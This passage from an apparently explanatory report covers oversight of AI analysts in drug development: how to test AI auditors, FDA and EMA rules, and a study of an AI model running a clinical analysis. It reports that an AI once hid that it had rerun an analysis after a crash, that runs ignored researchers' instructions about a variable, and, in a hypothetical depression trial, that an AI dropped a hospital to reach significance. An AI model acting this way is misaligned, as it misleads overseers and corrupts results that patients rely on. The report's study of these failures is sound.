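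A stronger Claude model also caught fewer faults than GPT-5.6-terra in the short programs, but it raised fewer false alarms. When Dong counted every objection instead of only the serious ones, the Claude model caught more. The comparison therefore depends partly on how readily each model flags problems. Pooling 20 readings from three auditors raised the catch rate to 48.2%, but also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

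A strong model from a second company is still worth using, because it costs little and runs of a single model tend to make the same choices. The auditor's instructions should stay fixed, because in Dong's tests on scientific code, describing the task differently cut false flags from 68.7% to 36.0% but also lowered the share of faults caught from 87.7% to 72.8%.

**Plant discrepancies and count the misses.** A journal or regulator can measure its own auditor this way:

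1. Choose reports that two people have compared with their plans and found faithful.
2. Make copies and plant one discrepancy in each. The copy might move the time point from week 8 to week 12, promote a secondary outcome, or turn "benefit not shown" into "a promising improvement".
3. Mix the copies and the originals into the auditor's normal work.
4. Count the planted discrepancies that it misses and the originals that it flags.
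5. Read every flag on an original before calling it false.

The last step matters because Dong's AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, and 8 of the flags were for real mistakes Dong had made in constructing the reports.

Each kind of discrepancy needs its own count. In the data tables, the auditor caught 46% of the planted faults overall but missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled outcome column. The number of planted discrepancies also has to be reasonably large. An auditor that misses 3 of 60 has a measured miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be from 1% to 14%.

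A published benchmark can't replace this test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the share of errors AI verifiers found in policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, which suggests that many of the accuracy figures in older studies are out of date. But the 99% comes from the part of the benchmark with a single error to find, and the paper uses a different model to measure the share of flags that were correct. The benchmark's planted errors may also be easier to spot than errors that authors make by accident or try to hide.

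**People should audit a random sample.** The sample must include reports that the AI passed, since otherwise nobody would discover what it misses. If human auditors recheck 60 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the share of bad reports among the passes is probably below 5%. Showing that the share is probably below 1% takes about 300 rechecks with no errors found. At COMPare's pace, 60 audits would take between 60 and 420 hours, so journals might have to share the work. Random selection also deters an author who has learned to get reports past the AI, because a person might check any of them.

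The human auditors should reach their verdict before they see the AI's, so that they do not defer to it. They may lose little by working without AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams checked whether published results could be reproduced. Teams that used ChatGPT did no better than teams without it, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse than those that used it as an assistant. The result might differ with newer models.

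Automated checks produce so many flags that people also have to decide which to read first. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. At 27 minutes per article, reading those flags would take nearly 1,600 hours. At the same rate, checking the 11,078 drug trials with changed outcomes would take about 5,000 hours, almost three years of full-time work. Reviewers should start with flags on the primary outcome, the decision rule and the wording of the verdict, because these could change a study's main conclusion.

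## Applying the checks in drug development

Developing a drug usually takes ten years or more, and every step involves data analysis. Registration, locked plans and outside audits mainly cover the large trials near the end. An AI analyst has the most freedom at the start, when nobody outside the company sees the work, and after approval, when researchers study existing patient records.

### From the first target to patients' records

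Drug development begins with a search for a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Company scientists compare diseased and healthy tissue, study genetic data and read the literature, and AI can now do much of this. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse datasets, and notes that laboratories have confirmed several of the systems' findings.

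Nobody has to register a search for drug targets, and outsiders normally see only the targets that a company announces. Suppose an AI compares the activity of 20,000 genes in scarred and healthy lungs, and none of the genes is related to the disease. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 1,000 will differ significantly by chance, and the AI can write a plausible biological explanation for any of them.

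The usual defence of this freedom is that discovery is exploratory and later experiments will expose mistakes. That is mostly right, because a company that fools itself about a target wastes its own money. The defence is less convincing when the company shows the same analysis to investors or uses it to justify giving an untested drug to volunteers.

The next stage is testing in cells and animals, where safety studies already have fairly strict controls. US rules on good laboratory practice require a written protocol, a quality assurance unit separate from the study's staff, and an archive that FDA inspectors can examine. No equivalent rules cover studies of whether the drug works in animals. If a company tests a useless drug in six separate mouse experiments, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by chance, and the company can publish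 only that experiment.

Phase 1 trials test a drug in a small group of people, mainly to find a safe dose. The FDA and an ethics committee see the protocol before the trial begins. The US registration law does not cover trials until Phase 2, when the sponsor looks for signs of benefit and chooses the dose, patients and primary outcome for the final Phase 3 trials. An AI analyst can legitimately explore the data extensively in Phase 2, since a bad choice will probably lead to a failed Phase 3 trial.

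In Phase 3, all the checks apply together. The sponsor registers the primary outcome, its statisticians finish the analysis plan before unblinding, outsiders review any interim results, and the regulator examines the final results. An AI analyst that followed a good plan would have almost no choices left to make about the analysis.

After a drug is approved, analysts again have wide freedom in how they analyze data about it. Companies, universities and health agencies search insurance claims and hospital records for side effects and new uses. In a study of whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, an analyst might choose among three dates for the start of treatment, four comparison groups, two definitions of bleeding and five sets of adjustments, which makes 120 possible analyses. No US law requires a company to register such a study before it starts, and a registration date would be weak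 evidence that the plan came before the analysis, because the data already exist.

### What a regulator can do that a journal cannot

A regulator can intervene before a trial begins, whereas a journal editor usually first hears of it after it ends. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the FDA its protocol and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. If reviewers find the primary outcome vague, they can ask for a more precise one before the company collects any data.

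The FDA also receives each patient's results, so its statisticians can rerun the planned analysis. The agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list of its 2026 publications, includes a specification for submitting readings from continuous glucose monitors. In the depression trial, where the AI left out a hospital to get p = 0.03, the FDA's analysis would give p = 0.07. COMPare's team could not rerun trial analyses because it had only the published papers. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses.

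The FDA can also refuse approval, and a company cannot sell a drug in the United States without it, whereas researchers can send a rejected paper to another journal. The antidepressant files show that the agency reaches its own conclusions regardless of what journals publish.

The same files show that the FDA's review protects the decision to approve a drug but does little to correct the literature. The agency also cannot tell from re-running an analysis how many others the company tried, unless it has the plan and the run log.

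The FDA's reviewers have started to use AI. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency introduced a language model called Elsa to help write and summarise reports, and then announced plans to use AI agents in reviews. If the sponsor's AI analyst and the FDA's AI reviewer ran on the same model, they might fill a gap in the analysis plan in the same way. The agency should therefore ask which model the sponsor used.

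### The rules on AI in December 2026

Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Both terms still appear on its website, so finding these rules may require searching for both. According to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*, the change also covers the agency's letters, reports and policy documents. The new wording does not affect what the rules require.

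The most detailed document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision, and recommends seven steps. The table applies these steps to an AI analyst that runs the primary analysis of the depression trial.

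| Step | Application to the depression trial |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Does the drug reduce depression scores at week 8 more than placebo? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The AI writes and runs the analysis code, and a statistician separately programs the same analysis |
| 3. Assess the risk | A wrong answer would have serious consequences, but the second analysis limits the AI's influence, so the risk is medium |
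| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Give the AI simulated trials with known answers, and set the error rate it must not exceed |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the simulated trials |
| 6. Report the results and any deviations | Include the simulations that crashed |
| 7. Decide whether the AI is adequate | If it is not, add other evidence, test it further, add controls, change the approach or stop using it for this purpose |

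The medium rating follows one of the FDA's examples, in which an AI checks how full each vial of a drug is and the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. In the other example, which the FDA rates as high risk, an AI alone decides which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The rating for the depression trial would also be high if nobody repeated the AI's work.

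The guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as by drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study's results. But an AI that only writes up the numbers can still misstate the conclusion, so sponsors should count its work as part of the analysis rather than assume it is excluded.

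The FDA's seven steps suit a model built for one task better than a coding agent. For example, the agency asks sponsors to specify the data used to train any pre-trained model they rely on. Sponsors cannot do this for Claude or GPT-6, because the developers do not publish the full training data. The FDA also asks how sponsors tracked software version changes, but it does not ask for the prompts or the number of runs.

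The plan in step 4 covers how to test the AI and is separate from the trial's own analysis plan. A sponsor could complete all seven steps with an excellent AI and then have it try 90 specifications on the trial data. E9 would forbid that in a confirmatory trial, but a study of health records may have no locked plan to prevent it. The sponsor also doesn't have to publish its credibility plan, and in some cases it can keep the final report on file until the FDA asks for it.

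The guidance was not final by 20 October 2026, the date of the latest entries on the FDA's list. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also describes it as pending. The final version will not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something. According to RAPS, the trade group BIO has asked the agency to state that sponsors of models with little or no risk need not submit a plan or report. This would save some unnecessary paperwork, provided that sponsors don't decide for themselves which models are low-risk.

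The agency does have experience to draw on. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, though these came before today's coding agents. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's drug centre expanded its plans for the year to include guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre does not have to keep to those plans, and the timing is harder to predict because the commissioner who promoted AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left.

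In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (FDA, 2026). Under the sixth, which is the most relevant to an AI analyst, companies should document their data sources, processing steps and "analytical decisions" in enough detail for others to trace and verify them. This is close to a recommendation to keep a run log. None of the ten mentions registration or a fixed analysis plan. The FDA (2026) presented them as a foundation for good practice, so more detailed standards may follow.

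The EMA had already been more specific in a 2024 reflection paper, which treats AI models that process or analyse trial data as part of the statistical analysis. For late-stage trials, the EMA expects the analysis plan to describe a fully locked set of models. The paper isn't binding either, but it comes closer than any of the other documents to requiring a locked plan for an AI analyst.

The ICH's general guidelines apply whether a person or an AI does the analysis. Under E6(R3), its January 2025 guideline on good clinical practice, sponsors should write an analysis plan, justify any departure from it after unblinding, and keep the programs behind their reported results so that an inspector can trace each output. E20, the draft guideline on adaptive designs, would matter if a sponsor wanted an AI to choose which dose to drop halfway through a trial, but the FDA did not finalise it between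 January and October 2026.

Two other ICH guidelines became final in the United States in 2026. M14 covers how to plan, analyse and report safety studies that use health records, but not studies that look for new benefits. M11 sets a standard electronic structure for trial protocols, which may make audits easier because software could find the primary outcome in a labelled field instead of searching a long document.

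### Which parts of an analysis AI does reliably

The FDA's fourth step requires some way of testing an AI analyst, and a September 2026 study provides an example. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues used records of 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated for macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Fu had already published an analysis of these data, so the team had a script and results to compare with.

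The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 a total of 27 times. In nine runs it proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out an analysis plan, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

| Stage | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | Wrote 18 questions, which scored 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | Chose the right kind of analysis in all nine plans, but left some details vague |
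| Selecting patients | Lost 184 of 5,978 eyes in seven of the nine runs that used its own plan |
| Estimating typical times to an outcome | Gave nearly identical answers in all 17 completed runs |
| Fitting the main statistical model | Often used the wrong variables or scale |
| Copying results into text | Was accurate in nearly every run, but once did not disclose that it had rerun the analysis after a crash |
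| Writing conclusions | Was fully satisfactory in 8 of 17 summaries and made clinically meaningful errors in 2 |

Two of the best plans led to two of the worst analyses. One script entered vision in a form that its plan had not specified and then crashed, and the other included a variable that its plan had ruled out. The run with the vaguest plan, however, selected the right patients.

The researchers' own plan fixed most of the errors in patient selection but introduced another problem. The researchers had told the AI to leave the number of injections out of the main model and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. In the original analysis, patients who could read five more letters on the eye chart at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. In four of the eight runs, the figure was between 22% and 26%.

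Even with a locked plan, someone therefore needs to check that the code follows it. Running the same AI again may not catch errors, because Wu and colleagues found that runs in the same mode tended to repeat them. The lost eyes, for example, came from a rule that excluded patients whose values fell exactly on a limit. The plan might prevent some of these errors if it gave the model's full formula, instead of listing variables to leave out, and specified whether each limit includes the boundary value. A statistician should still compare the formula in the code with the one in the plan.

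The AI also rarely checked its own work unless asked. None of the original runs tested whether the data met the main model's assumptions, but 17 of 18 did in a follow-up with explicit instructions. In one run, a coding error reversed a result, so that better vision at the start appeared to predict a shorter period of good vision. The AI called this paradoxical and offered an explanation, whereas a clinician would probably have suspected a mistake.

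The study used one clean dataset and one model, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors. The AI could also recall some of the published results, including the figure of 5,978 eyes, but it didn't simply copy them, since its own code produced 5,794. Wu and colleagues recommend that other teams repeat the test on unpublished local data, which a drug company could do with its past trials.

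They also warn that checking the code line by line takes up much of the time that the AI saves. This matters little in a Phase 3 trial, where statisticians often program important analyses twice anyway. It is a bigger problem for a doctor who studies hospital records without a statistician and may be unable to check the code at all.

### What the rentosertib trial will test

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in GENESIS-IPF-3, which the company calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes rentosertib as an AI-designed drug that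 blocks a protein called TNIK.

A placebo-controlled trial can test some claims about rentosertib, but not others.

| Claim | Does the trial test it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib slows the loss of lung function | Yes, if lung function is the registered primary outcome | A second trial |
| It is safe | Partly, since a trial can miss rare harms | Monitoring after approval |
| It works by blocking TNIK | No, because patients would benefit equally if it worked in another way | Laboratory studies and measurements of TNIK activity in patients |
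| AI designed the molecule | No | Dated records from the discovery project |
| AI made the discovery faster or cheaper | No | A comparison of many AI and conventional projects |
| AI-found drugs succeed more often | No | A count of all such drugs that entered trials, including the failures |

The checks cover safety only partly because a trial may include too few patients to reveal a rare side effect. If 500 patients took the drug and none had a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

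Investors and governments care most about the last claim, but a single trial provides very little evidence for or against it. Suppose conventional drugs succeed in Phase 3 half the time and finding drugs with AI would raise that rate to 70%. A success for rentosertib would then be only 1.4 times as likely with this advantage as without it, and five successes in a row for AI-found drugs would be only about 5.4 times as likely. Someone also has to decide before the results arrive which drugs count as "AI-found". Otherwise companies could promote the successes as products of AI and stop mentioning AI when a drug fails, which would be outcome switching across the industry. A public list of AI-found drugs, with each entry dated before the drug's first trial, would prevent this.

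The first claim matters most to patients, and the trial tests it equally well whether the idea came from an AI or a chemist. That is the best argument for leaving discovery out of the FDA's guidance. The argument depends on a good analysis plan, as another trial in the same disease shows. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb compared two doses of admilparant with placebo in about 1,255 patients. The primary outcome was the change over 52 weeks in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The 60 mg dose was significantly better than placebo, but the 120 mg dose was not.

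Whether the 60 mg result counts as confirmation depends on how the plan handled the two doses. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two doses will look significantly better than a shared placebo group is about 4.5%, instead of 2.5% for a single dose. A plan can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each dose. It can also test the higher dose first and test the lower one only if the higher one succeeds, but under that plan the 60 mg result would not count. The company presumably followed a plan that allowed its claim, but Johnson notes that its announcement included no effect sizes or p-values, so readers could not check.

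### Minimum checks at each stage

The checks can be light where a later experiment will reveal a mistake, and should be strictest where an analysis determines which drugs patients take. In the table, a "rule" is a law or a final guideline that regulators expect sponsors to follow, and a "proposal" is a check that would fill a gap in those rules.

| Stage | Status | Minimum check | Who runs it | What happens on failure |
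|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | Proposal | Log every target that the AI ranked, then test the chosen ones in new data with a plan fixed beforehand | A company scientist outside the project | The company drops the target or labels the finding exploratory, including to investors |
| Animal studies of benefit | Proposal | Register the primary outcome and the number of animals, and report every experiment | The ethics committee that approves the animal work | The regulator gives the results no weight when it decides whether to allow a human trial |
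| Animal safety studies | Rule | Follow a written protocol and keep the raw data | The company's quality assurance unit and FDA inspectors | The FDA can disregard the study or block the human trial |
| Phase 1 | Rule | Review the protocol before the trial begins | The FDA and an ethics committee | The trial does not start |
| Phase 2 | Rule | Register the trial and post its results | The FDA | The FDA can publish a notice and impose fines |
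| Phase 2 | Proposal | Keep a run log of how the AI chose the dose and primary outcome for Phase 3 | The sponsor's lead statistician | The sponsor justifies the choice from the logged results or repeats the analysis |
| Phase 3 | Rule | Finish the analysis plan before unblinding | The sponsor's statisticians, whose records inspectors can examine | The FDA can treat the result as exploratory and refuse approval |
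| Phase 3 | Proposal | Lock the AI model, prompts and code, and keep the real data from the AI until then | An independent custodian | A statistician who has not seen the results carries out the planned analysis without the AI |
| Application for approval | Rule | Submit patient-level data so that the FDA can repeat the analysis | FDA statisticians | The FDA can ask for more evidence or refuse approval |
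| Application for approval | Proposal | Submit the run log and compare the code with the plan | FDA statisticians, with an AI model different from the sponsor's | The review stops until a named person at the company explains each difference |
| Safety studies of health records | Rule | Plan, analyse and report the study according to M14 | The sponsor, with review by the regulator | The regulator can give the study less weight |
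| All studies of health records | Proposal | Release the outcome data only after the researchers register a plan, and count every query | The organisation that holds the records | The result counts as exploratory and cannot support a new use of the drug |
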